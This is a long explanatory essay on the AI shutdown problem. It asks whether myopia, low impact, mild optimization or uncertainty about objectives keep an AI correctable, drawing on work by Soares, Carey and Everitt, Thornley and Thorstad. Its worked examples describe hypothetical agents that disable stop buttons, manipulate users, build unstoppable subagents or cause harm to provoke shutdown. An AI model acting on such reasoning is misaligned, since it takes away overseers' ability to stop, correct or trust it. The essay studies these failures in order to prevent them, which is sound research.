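# Do myopia, low impact, mild optimization and uncertainty keep an AI system correctable?

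## The four properties and the question asked of them

An AI system is correctable if its overseers, the people entitled to stop, correct or retrain it, can still do so once it is running. Ordinary software is correctable without anyone designing for it, because a programmer who finds a bug can halt the program and rewrite it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) observed that this may not be true of a system with general intelligence equal to or greater than that of people, because it might be able to resist being switched off. They called the property they wanted in such a system corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and ensures that any new agent it creates is also corrigible.

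Soares and colleagues found no design that met even a reduced version of the requirements for correctability, in which the only correction is a single shutdown button. Other researchers have studied properties that look easier to build. A system might consider only the near future, change little, stop short of maximizing, or be unsure what people want. Each of these properties seems to remove part of the reason a system would have for resisting its overseers, but it is often hard to tell whether it removes enough for them to be able to stop or change the system.

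### Why most goals give a reason to avoid being stopped

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) makes the basic argument with a chess example. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to prevent that. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Both describe an instrumental incentive, a reason to do something because it helps with a goal and not because it has value in itself. A robot can have this incentive without a fear of death or an evolutionary past.

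The same reasoning applies to changes to the goal. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the example of a system that maximizes the number of titanium cubes in the world. If its developers gave it another goal, the future would hold fewer cubes, so the system, judging by its current goal, counts the change as a loss. Soares and colleagues stress that this is true even when the system knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal. This is a problem because people most need to correct a system when its goal is wrong.

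There are exceptions. Omohundro mentions "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that confuses the value of getting closer to its goal with the goal's own reward. Even if its goal is to shut down, such an agent may stay on indefinitely, because it gets credit for each step towards shutdown. An agent might also gain from changing its goals. In an example from the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes other agents more willing to deal with it.

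How much the argument proves is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for what people ask, and that survival can help with one goal without serving the whole set. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that would like to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. But Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that rational choice is biased towards preserving an agent's desires even if those desires are random. The argument therefore seems unable to predict what a particular system will do, but a narrower claim survives Thorstad's objection. A goal that contains nothing in favour of correction usually gives an agent a reason to avoid correction, and a designer has to add something to remove or outweigh that reason.

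### States, rewards and discounting

Most of the formal work uses a Markov decision process, or MDP. The world is in one of a set of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each step also yields a number, the reward. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ^*k*. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps counts as 8.1. If γ is 1, later rewards count in full, and if it is 0, only the immediate reward counts. A maximizer picks the course of action with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

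In such a model, shutdown is usually a state that leads only to itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent whose first move can be into a room on the left, into a room on the right that gives it more power over its future, or into permanent shutdown. In a certain sense, "most" reward functions rank the right-hand room above the left-hand one, and rank both rooms above shutdown because a shut-down agent has only one future left.

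A small example shows what "most" can mean. Suppose the agent can settle in one place in the left room, in two places in the right room, or in shutdown. Suppose also that the reward of each of these four options is drawn at random from the same distribution, and that the agent is so patient that only where it settles matters. Each option is equally likely to be the best, so the agent chooses shutdown one time in four. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) states the general result more strongly, saying that agents avoid shutdown under almost all reward functions. That would be an overstatement in a world this small, but the share of reward functions that favor shutdown shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. All of these results assume that rewards are drawn at random, which is not how developers choose them.

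### The stop button

A smaller example is enough to compare the four properties. An agent has a task that pays 10 if it finishes and 0 if someone stops it. With probability 1/2, its overseers will press a stop button before it finishes. The agent can disable the button first, at a cost of 1, and then it finishes for certain. It counts the later payment in full. Its two options are worth:

- working normally: 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5
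- disabling the button, then working: 10 − 1 = 9

A maximizer disables the button because leaving it working would halve the agent's expected reward. The reward includes no term for survival or for hostility to the overseers.

More generally, let the task be worth *V*, let *p* be the probability of a press, and let *c* be the value the agent loses by disabling the button. Disabling is worth *V* − *c* and working normally is worth (1 − *p*)*V*, so the maximizer disables the button whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. Here *pV* is 5, so the agent would accept any loss below 5 to disable the button. The overseers could change its choice by raising *c* above 5, or by pressing the button less than one time in ten. The second remedy is poor because it keeps the button working only if the overseers hardly ever use it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*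 compares the same two quantities, the probability of shutdown and the practical losses from a confrontation.

An obvious fix is to reward the agent for stopping when told to, but the reward can be too small or too large. If the agent receives *s* after a press, working normally is worth 5 + *s*/2 and disabling is still worth 9, so the agent still prefers disabling when *s* is below 8. Soares and colleagues proved that such a threshold exists whenever the agent can give up some reward to make a press less likely. They also proved that too large a reward gives the agent a reason to get itself stopped, which it could do by deliberately causing harm until the overseers press the button.

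Thornley considers a similar choice between leaving the button alone, trying to prevent a press and trying to cause one. He shows that more patient agents will sacrifice more in advance to influence the button. But patience is also much of what makes an agent useful on long tasks, so making an agent less patient would make it less useful for them.

### Four proposals for weakening the incentive

Each property changes a different part of the stop-button calculation. Myopia gives the later 10 less weight, and low impact adds a penalty for disabling the button. Mild optimization replaces the rule of choosing the option with the highest number. Uncertainty makes the system unsure that the 10 is correct, so a press of the button can be evidence about whether it is.

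Strictly, myopia means having a goal with a discount factor of 0; more loosely, it means ignoring everything beyond a short horizon. Shutdown deprives an agent of later rewards, so an agent that gives those rewards no weight should have no reason to resist it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) proposed a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximizes reward only within the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room, so anything it might cause outside would come too late to affect that reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) presents the design as a constructed exception to the rule that most goals favour gaining power. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a related idea from Paul Christiano,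 in which the agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after long consideration, instead of choosing actions by their actual results. Christiano hoped that such an agent would fail gracefully, with a careless overseer getting a listless agent rather than an opponent, and that it could correct flaws in its own design if the overseer approved.

Low impact means that the agent changes little in the world beyond what its task needs. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein developed the idea in 2017. The usual method is an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how far its effects depart from a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Impact penalties are appealing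 because seizing resources or escaping control looks like a large change by almost any measure, so a designer would not have to list the forbidden acts. Soares and colleagues had already argued against such lists. If an agent gains by misleading its programmers but is penalized for "deception", it has a reason to search for ways of misleading them that the definition misses. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. A general impact penalty is harder to evade than a list, but it too penalizes the behavior without removing the agent's original incentive.

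Mild optimization means choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best available. The economist Herbert Simon's satisficer accepts any option whose value reaches a threshold. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from 2016, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what a human worker might do, and samples at random from the best fraction *q* of it. Both rest on the idea that sabotage is rare among ordinary ways of doing a job. An agent that settles for less than the best, or stays close to what people do, has less reason to look for sabotage than a maximizer, which searches every option and will find sabotage if it raises its score.

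Uncertainty about the objective works differently, because it gives the system a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell model a robot that knows its estimate of what is valuable may be wrong. If a human who knows better moves to switch it off, the robot learns that its plan is probably worse than it had estimated, so stopping serves its own objective. Soares and colleagues had raised a doubt about this approach a year earlier, using the example of an agent that maximizes people's internal satisfaction and is uncertain only about what produces it. Its programmers expect to correct it by showing dissatisfaction. The agent would accept evidence about whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

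### Less likely, or ruled out

These hopes can support two claims. One is that a property makes resistance less likely. The other is that the property entails correctability, meaning that, under stated assumptions about the agent's situation and its overseers, every agent with the property is correctable. Even a thousand examples of obedient agents would not prove the entailment. A separation is an example of an agent that has the property but is not correctable. A single separation refutes the entailment, even if the example is contrived, but it may not weaken the claim about likelihood.

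*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) accepts that a system learning what people value has an incentive to follow shutdown instructions, on the assumption that the instructions carry information about which actions lead to valuable outcomes. It then gives scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove that incentive. So uncertainty can help a great deal, but it guarantees nothing once that assumption fails. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) does prove a guarantee. It defines a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and shows that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour. But shutdown instructability is already close to correctability. A proof that started from myopia or low impact would be more surprising, and more useful if either is easier to build.

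Entailment may be too high a standard. Thorstad warns that some designs meant to remove resistance to shutdown perform much worse, and that the danger may not justify the loss. Where resistance is unlikely and does little damage, lowering its probability may be enough. The case for guarantees is strongest for very capable agents. If such an agent gains by getting around its overseers, it may search for rare opportunities to do so, and if it escapes, the overseers can no longer correct the fault that led to the escape.

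Some systems are correctable for reasons unrelated to these four properties. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which cannot interfere with an attempt to shut it down and probably does not know that such an attempt is possible, so its goals do not affect whether it is correctable. A fair test of a property needs an agent that could resist, which is why the agent in the stop-button example can disable the button.

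### Goal, training and reasoning

Words such as "myopic" can describe a goal, a training process or a trained system's reasoning. A goal is myopic if its discount factor is 0. Training is myopic if it never reinforces an action for that action's later consequences. A system's reasoning is myopic if the system does not choose actions by looking ahead to distant results. These are easy to confuse, but training can be myopic without making the system's reasoning myopic. Suppose an overseer scores each action immediately, according to how much finished work it seems likely to produce. The training is myopic because later outcomes never affect the score. But the system can earn high scores by forecasting outcomes itself, so it may learn to plan far ahead.

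The same gap arises with low impact and uncertainty. A system trained with an impact penalty may not avoid side effects in new situations, and a system trained with uncertain rewards may act on a fixed, confident estimate of the reward. Thorstad discusses a model by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in which training settles what an agent does in the states it has visited but leaves its goal completely undetermined everywhere else. Thorstad finds this implausible because modern systems do generalize to new cases. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good reason to reject the extreme version of the model, but it does not show that the intended property generalizes. Applying a theorem about agents with a discount factor of 0 to a system trained one step at a time therefore requires separate evidence about what that system learned.

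## How "can still be corrected" has been defined

Whether a property such as myopia keeps an agent correctable depends on how "correctable" is defined. An agent might stop whenever it is told to, but keep its overseers from learning that they should tell it to stop. It might also stop promptly when told, but have already started other programs that keep running without it. Researchers' definitions treat these cases differently, so an agent can meet one definition but not another.

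### The criteria of 2015

Soares and colleagues set four criteria for a corrigible agent: it must tolerate correction, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repair safety measures, and stay correctable as it changes itself or builds successors. These criteria depend on one another. Tolerating shutdown, for example, would achieve little without the other three. Programmers whom the agent has deceived may see no reason to press the shutdown button, pressing a broken button does nothing, and a successor without a button keeps running after the original has stopped.

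To study the problem mathematically, Soares and colleagues reduced it to a shutdown button and three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent maximizes a utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number. They looked for a function that:

- gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button
- gives it no reason to prevent a press
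- gives it no reason to cause a press
- gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise makes it pursue its normal task

These requirements all concern incentives, so an agent with no reason to prevent a button press meets the requirement about prevention even if it jams the button by accident. The list also leaves open how many resources an agent should devote to staying stoppable. Soares and colleagues point out that this shouldn't take priority over everything else, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

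### A model of shutdown

Carey and Everitt wanted a definition that would support proofs, and in *Human Control* they describe what happens instead of what the agent has reason to do. Their model of a shutdown problem contains a chain of five variables, each of which can affect the next:

*D*₁ → *H* → *D*₂ → *S* → *U*

*D*₁ is the agent's first decision. *H* is the human's request, where *H* = 0 means "shut down". *D*₂ is the agent's second decision, made after the request. *S* is whether the agent has shut down, where *S* = 0 means it has. *U* is how well things turn out for the human.

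Keeping *D*₂ separate from *S* lets the model represent an agent that decides to stop but can't, because its first decision created subagents that carry on. *S* is 0 only when all the subagents have stopped too. The model also covers cases where a human shuts the agent down whatever it decides. The agent's goal appears nowhere in the chain, so the model can be used to compare different kinds of agent, including a maximizer, a satisficer and an agent with no clear goal.

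Carey and Everitt's running example is a future chatbot, trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. Some users get value from the conversation (*L* = 1) and others would be better off without it (*L* = 0), with equal probability. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user (*M* = 1) or not (*M* = 0), and after hearing the request it decides whether to continue. The equations are:

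- *H* = *L* without manipulation, and *H* = 1 − *L* with it
- *S* = 1 if the chatbot continues, and 0 if it stops
- *U* = *S*(2*L* − 1)

A user gains 1 if a valuable conversation continues, loses 1 if a worthless one continues, and gets 0 if the chatbot stops. Users who haven't been manipulated ask the chatbot to stop exactly when stopping would make them better off, and manipulation reverses their requests.

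### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define three conditions. An agent is obedient if

P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1.

The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation. It means that someone sets the request to "shut down", whatever the human would otherwise have asked for. Without it, an agent could satisfy the definition by arranging never to receive an order to stop, since it would then never have disobeyed one. Carey and Everitt call this weaker condition "obedience on distribution", meaning that the agent obeys the orders it actually receives.

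The human is vigilant if

E[*U* | *i*] < E[*U*_{*S*=0} | *i*] implies *H* = 0,

where *i* is the information the human has when making the request, and *U*_{*S*=0} is the utility that would result if the agent shut down. In words, the human asks for a shutdown whenever, on the available information, letting the agent carry on would be worse. Asking too often is allowed, and a human who always asks is vigilant. The more the human knows about what the agent will do, the fewer unnecessary requests vigilance takes. Although this condition describes the human, the agent has to ensure that it holds with probability 1.

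An agent is cautious if

E[*U*_{*S*=0}] ≥ 0,

where 0 stands for a neutral outcome. This condition deals with agents that make themselves indispensable. If stopping an agent would do great damage, a vigilant human may never ask it to stop, and the agent can then avoid shutdown without disobeying or deceiving anyone. Because the formula takes an average, a cautious agent could still be disastrous to stop in some situations if stopping it did enough good in others.

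Carey and Everitt call an agent that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable". In the chatbot example, stopping always gives the user 0, so the chatbot is cautious whatever it does, and only its obedience and vigilance vary. Carey and Everitt discuss the first and last rows of this table, and the middle two follow from the same equations.

| What the chatbot does | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | User's expected utility |
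|---|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate, does as asked | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulates, does as asked | Yes | No | −1/2 |
| Does not manipulate, never stops | No | Yes | 0 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite of what the user asks | No | Yes | 1/2 |

The chatbot that manipulates users and then obeys them is the worst of the four. It follows every instruction, but it stops for the users who value it and keeps talking to those who don't, so obedience alone is a poor definition of correctability.

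In the last row, manipulation reverses the user's request and the chatbot reverses it again, so the conversation stops exactly when stopping is better for the user. The user still counts as vigilant because the definition depends on what the agent actually does, and this agent never continues when it should stop. On average, these users do as well as those in the first row, but their instructions do the opposite of what they intended.

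### What the three conditions guarantee

Carey and Everitt call an agent beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least 0, and they prove that every shutdown instructable agent is beneficial. The proof sorts the situations in which the human might make a request into two groups. If carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets exactly what a shutdown gives. In all other situations, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over both groups gives

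E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*_{*S*=0}],

and caution means that the right-hand side is at least 0.

Obedience and vigilance only ensure that the human does no worse than with a shutdown. Suppose an agent takes over a city's electricity supply and runs it badly. Letting it continue leaves the city 60 below neutral, and cutting it off leaves the city 100 below. Caution rules this agent out, even though it would obey an order to stop and a vigilant human would leave it running.

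Being beneficial is a much weaker property than being shutdown instructable. The chatbot that never stops still counts as beneficial, because its users' gains and losses sum to 0. Correctable agents are beneficial in this model, but finding that an agent is beneficial doesn't show that anyone can correct it.

The match with the 2015 criteria is close but incomplete. Obedience covers assistance with shutdown. It also requires a shutdown request to lead to shutdown, which rules out a broken button. Because *S* includes subagents, it rules out subagents that nobody can stop. Manipulation is only partly covered. A cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, lies or silence to avoid a shutdown, but it can still influence people's moods, preferences or other instructions, as long as it does enough good at the same time. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while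 manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

Soares and colleagues also required that an agent not *attempt* to manipulate anyone, which is a condition on its intentions. Carey and Everitt's conditions are about behavior and its results. They are easier to test, because a tester doesn't need access to the agent's internal workings or have to assume that it maximizes anything. But whether an agent meets them depends on the particular people involved. The same agent might ensure vigilance in an expert who reads its logs but not in a distracted one.

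### If the human's values were different

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it is certain to stop whenever continuing would be worse for the human than stopping, whether or not anyone tells it to. This requirement does not depend on constant supervision, which is often impractical. Every shutdown instructable agent meets it, and any cautious agent that meets it is beneficial. But shutdown alignment does not ensure that an agent follows instructions, since the chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask is also shutdown aligned.

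Carey and Everitt use Alexander Turner's idea of non-obstruction to show what is wrong with that chatbot. They describe it as a test of what would happen if people changed their minds. The agent's behavior stays fixed, while what the human values changes and, if necessary, so does how the human makes requests. The agent is non-obstructive across a set of such changes if, after every change in the set, the human does at least as well with the agent as with a shutdown.

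Suppose the only change is that the chatbot's users now care solely about whether it does as they ask. They gain 1 when it does and lose 1 when it doesn't. The chatbot always does the opposite, so they always lose 1. If it had been off, it would have matched their requests half the time, for an average of 0. The chatbot is therefore obstructive, even though it stopped whenever it should have under the users' original values. It had worked out what they wanted, and it benefited them only as long as it was right about that.

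Turner had suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems, and Michael Dennis that corrigibility might be the only way to get non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt proved a version of both conjectures, showing that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. The restriction is needed because a human who stopped paying attention could end up worse off through no fault of the agent.

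One direction of the proof is short. Obedience doesn't depend on what the human values, since it describes what happens after someone sets the request to "shut down". Vigilance still holds by assumption, so the earlier argument shows that the human does at least as well as with a shutdown.

For the other direction, suppose that the agent might ignore a request to stop in some situation, however rare. Suppose also that a human makes the request in that situation and would lose so much if ignored that a shutdown would be better for them. The agent is then obstructive. A similar argument applies to an agent that lets vigilance lapse, except that the enormous loss occurs in the situation where the human should have asked and didn't.

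The second argument shows how strict the standard is. Because the imagined loss can be as large as the proof needs, an agent that ignores one request in a million fails the standard, just like one that ignores half of them. This strictness is appropriate for a guarantee that has to hold whatever people value. It is less helpful for judging how dangerous a given system is, and Carey and Everitt expect that in some cases existing methods will not ensure vigilance with probability 1.

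The theorem leaves out caution. The agent that runs the city's electricity badly is non-obstructive, because the city does better with it than it would after a sudden shutdown. The agent's earlier damage would count against it if the outcome were compared with a world in which nobody had ever switched it on, but Carey and Everitt's comparison starts after that damage.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that always stops when it should must also let people instruct it, provided the agent is cautious, doesn't shut down every time, has full control over whether it shuts down, and remains uncertain about what the human values. Uncertain here means that if the human has asked for a shutdown or has failed to be vigilant, nothing the agent observes can rule out that a shutdown would be better. Such an agent can't safely carry on against a request, because for all it knows the human is right.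 The theorem guarantees only the weaker, on-distribution form of obedience. It doesn't apply to the manipulative chatbot, which isn't uncertain because it knows that it reversed the request and can therefore work out what the user wants. The theorem connects Carey and Everitt's definitions to agents that learn human preferences.

### Removing the incentive to obstruct

Two designs meant to make an agent indifferent to its stop button show why an agent with no incentive to obstruct its overseers may still obstruct them.

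Utility indifference comes from Stuart Armstrong. If someone presses the button, the agent receives the utility it would have expected without a press. In the stop-button example, the agent expected 5 from working normally and 9 from disabling the button first. With this compensation, it gets 10 whether it finishes or someone stops it, so working normally is worth 10. Disabling the button is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

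In general, let *T* be the agent's score for its normal task and *B* its score for shutting down properly after a press. If its first action is *a*, then after a press it receives *B* plus an adjustment:

*f*(*a*) = E[*T* | no press, *a*] − E[*B* | press, *a*]

The adjustment depends only on the first action, so after a press the agent still maximizes *B* by shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved this and also proved that the agent will not accept any loss, however small, to change the probability of a press.

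They then proved that the agent won't give up any utility to keep its subagents stoppable either. Their example is an agent that writes the software for the heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose that making the machines halt when someone presses the button would lower the agent's utility by 0.1, and that *B* includes a penalty of 1,000 if they keep moving after a press. If the agent does the extra work, it gets 9.9 whether or not someone presses the button. If it skips the work, it gets 10 whether or not someone does, because the adjustment rises by 1,000 after a press to cancel the penalty. So it skips the work. It would do so however little utility it gained and however large the penalty, because until someone presses the button, it acts exactly as if nobody ever will.

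The adjustment can create a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score given no press is 10, and the adjustment gives it 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, and warn that an agent without access to its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press the button for it.

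Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, avoids both problems. The agent chooses the behavior that maximizes

E[*T* | do(*H* = 1)] + E[*B* | do(*H* = 0)].

The agent plans for one world where someone has told it to continue and another where someone has told it to stop, and ignores any influence it has over which one occurs. In the construction example, skipping the work saves 0.1 in the first world but loses 1,000 in the second, so the agent makes the machines stoppable. In the coin example, the arm no longer helps, because setting the request to "continue" gives no information about the coin, which still has an even chance of landing tails.

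Neither design gives the agent a reason to keep its overseers informed. Carey and Everitt construct an example in which manipulating the human earns the agent a small reward directly. This human asks for a shutdown whenever it would be better, but may fail to ask if manipulated. Agents of both designs manipulate the human and then obey whatever request follows. They gain nothing from preventing a shutdown request, but may do so as a side effect of manipulating the human for the reward.

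*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) distinguishes instrumental control incentives from impact incentives. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if it can gain by influencing it. An impact incentive covers any tendency to influence it, even as a side effect. Indifference removes the instrumental control incentive over the human's request, but the side effects remain.

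Carey and Everitt's proofs about these designs rest on assumptions that reflect this gap. For each design, they show that a large enough penalty for failing to stop makes the agent shutdown instructable, though only in the weaker sense for utility indifference. But both proofs assume that the agent will be cautious and that its behavior will leave the human vigilant, so they derive only obedience. For utility indifference, they must also assume that obedience is still possible after the agent's first decision, which is not true in the construction example. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a later safety layer that counteracts an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. Carey and Everitt class it with utility indifference and conclude that no algorithm up to that point had met all of the 2015 criteria.

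The same objection applies to the four properties. Myopia, for example, is supposed to remove the system's reason to resist shutdown, but removing it doesn't guarantee that people will know when to ask for a shutdown or that every subagent will stop.

### Requiring the conditions directly

An alternative is to write the definition into the agent's instructions. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm, constrained optimization, in which the agent maximizes its reward *R* but may only choose among behaviors that satisfy all three conditions. Because these constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability, the algorithm outputs a shutdown instructable agent if at least one such behavior exists.

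Carey and Everitt themselves raise a serious objection. The formulas for vigilance and caution both contain *U*, the human's true utility, so the algorithm needs a correct description of what people value as input. Developers who had that description could build an agent that maximized *U*, and would have much less need to correct it. People want correctable systems largely because they expect to make mistakes in describing their values, and the algorithm doesn't protect them from those mistakes.

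The algorithm may still be useful as a target for methods that need less information. To help people stay vigilant, Carey and Everitt suggest that AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, or that an agent could learn to explain the consequences of its plans. For caution, they suggest penalties that favor small or reversible effects, including attainable utility preservation. On this view, low impact could meet one of the three conditions while other methods met the other two.

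Obedience doesn't require knowledge of human values, but it does require a definition of shutdown, which is harder to give than it sounds. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if someone presses the button while it is halfway through constructing a building. Letting go of the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building apart would keep parts of the agent active for hours or days. Carey and Everitt suggest that a system should ideally stop influencing the world and hand back control responsibly. This aim is sensible, but it gives the agent some discretion over how long it takes to stop.

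### A narrower requirement

In June 2026, Thorstad proposed a less demanding version of the shutdown problem, which is to design agents that shut down on request in certain circumstances, do not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. This version leaves out deception, the repair of safety measures and the preservation of control as the agent changes. It also drops the requirement, kept in Thornley's version, that agents not cause a shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

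Thorstad is mainly concerned with arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival, so only circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe matter, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. This makes it easier to prove that one property entails another and harder to find a case where it doesn't. For example, a chatbot that refuses to end a conversation fails Carey and Everitt's test of obedience, but it isn't a counterexample under Thorstad's formulation.

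The narrower requirement suits Thorstad's purpose, since an argument about catastrophe needs evidence about catastrophic situations. It is less suitable for deciding whether overseers can correct a system. One reason is that it only forbids the agent to *try* to prevent requests. An agent that neither hides nor reveals a coming disaster meets this requirement even if nobody ever asks it to stop, but it would fail a requirement of vigilance.

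Second, it requires the agent, rather than the human, to judge the situation. In Carey and Everitt's model, the human judges whether a shutdown is needed, and the agent obeys regardless. Under Thorstad's formulation, an agent may refuse if the situation isn't catastrophic, so one that mistakes a catastrophe for something less serious could refuse to shut down. Tests would have trouble detecting this. Thorstad objects that a leading experiment on shutdown resistance in language models involved no significant harm, and so gives little evidence about resistance in a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, obedience in harmless tests gives limited evidence that an agent would obey in a catastrophe.

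### A checklist

Unconditional obedience is therefore the better standard for testing an entailment, even if something weaker would be enough for many uses. Together, the 2015 criteria and Carey and Everitt's conditions give five questions to ask about an agent that has one of the four properties:

- Obedience: would it stop if someone told it to, even in situations where nobody is likely to?
- Vigilance: will its overseers know enough, and be free enough from its influence, to ask whenever carrying on would be worse?
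- Caution: can they stop it without leaving people worse off than a neutral outcome?
- Repair of safety measures: does it fix or report a broken button, monitor or log?
- Subagents: does everything it has created, instructed or left behind stop as well?

In Carey and Everitt's model, obedience already includes stopping subagents and having a working button. Both are still worth checking separately because the model covers a single request, whereas a real system might run for months, and a fault that is harmless today could prevent a shutdown later. An agent that has the property but fails any of the five points is a separation. A proof of entailment has to cover all five points and, because vigilance depends partly on the overseers, state what it assumes about them.

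## Myopia: theorems, arguments and counterexamples

An agent with a discount factor of 0 values only its immediate reward, so it has no reason to give up any of it to prevent a future shutdown. Whether this makes the agent correctable depends on how much can happen in one step, how its rewards are calculated, and what it does when its overseers ask it to stop.

### The case for a discount factor of 0

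In the stop-button example, paying 1 to disable the button is worth 9 to a far-sighted agent, and working normally is worth 5. Now suppose that disabling the button takes a step of its own and that the payment of 10 comes in a later step. With a discount factor of 0, the options at the first step are worth:

- working normally: 0
- disabling the button: −1

The agent leaves the button alone.

For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the result depends on how far away the reward is. If it comes *k* steps after the choice, disabling the button is worth 10γ^*k* − 1 and working normally is worth 5γ^*k*, so the agent disables the button whenever γ^*k* is greater than 1/5. The agent therefore disables it at any discount factor above 0.2 when the reward is one step away, above about 0.85 when it is ten steps away, and above about 0.98 when it is a hundred steps away.

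A small discount factor also limits how much reward the agent will give up to avoid shutdown. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 10, all the rewards that a shutdown could take away are worth at most 10γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.1, that is about 1.1. Developers who couldn't make the discount factor exactly 0 could still rely on the agent to leave the shutdown button alone if interfering with it always meant giving up more reward than this.

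An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone may still not obey it. If the button cuts the power, the agent doesn't have to cooperate. But if the button only sends a request to stop, a myopic agent will keep working when stopping gives no reward and another step of work gives, say, 0.1.

An agent can be rewarded for stopping when asked, but the size of the reward is hard to set if the agent is far-sighted. If the reward is too small, the agent still disables the button, and if it is too large, the agent has a reason to provoke a press. A discount factor of 0 removes both problems if the request comes in a later step, because the agent ignores future reward and so won't give up immediate reward to prevent or cause a request. Once the request arrives, the reward for stopping is immediate, and the agent stops if that brings more reward than any other action in that step.

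So myopia does support a limited guarantee. If interference never brings a reward in the same step, and stopping earns the most reward once someone has asked for it, then the agent stops whenever a request reaches it and never sacrifices reward to influence whether a request comes. The guarantee doesn't cover interference that requires no sacrifice. If disabling the button didn't reduce the agent's reward, disabling it and leaving it alone would both be worth 0, and the agent's goal wouldn't determine which it did.

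### Thornley's theorems about patience

Thornley proved three theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. The theorems describe an agent by its preferences, so they also apply to agents that don't maximize a reward. Under the first theorem's conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. One condition is that the agent thinks at least one step ahead.

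The second theorem implies that useful agents will usually have such a preference. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are consistent and cover every pair, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of them.

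The first theorem assumes that interfering with the button uses no resources, while the third, about patience, allows for interference that does. Let *L* be any course of events in which the agent keeps running. Let *L*⁺ be the same except that the agent does worse by an amount *e* at an early step and better by *ke* at a later one. Let *L*⁻ be the same as *L* except that the agent does better by *e* at the early step and worse by *le* at the later one. The agent is patient in this case if it prefers *L*⁺ to *L*, and *L* to *L*⁻.

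Now let *S* be a course of events that matches *L* until the later step, when someone presses the button and the agent shuts down. Thornley assumes that the agent can rank any two courses of events, with ties allowed, and that its rankings are transitive. There are two possibilities:

- The agent ranks *L* at least as high as *S*. It then prefers *L*⁺ to *S*, so it would give up *e* at the early step to stay on.
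- The agent ranks *S* at least as high as *L*. It then prefers *S* to *L*⁻, so it would give up *e* at the early step to be shut down.

Either way, the agent will accept an early loss to influence whether the button is pressed. A more patient agent needs smaller values of *k* and *l*, so it will accept a larger loss now for the same later gain. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and values a shutdown the same as a step with no discoveries. It will then give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown and discover 101 at the second.

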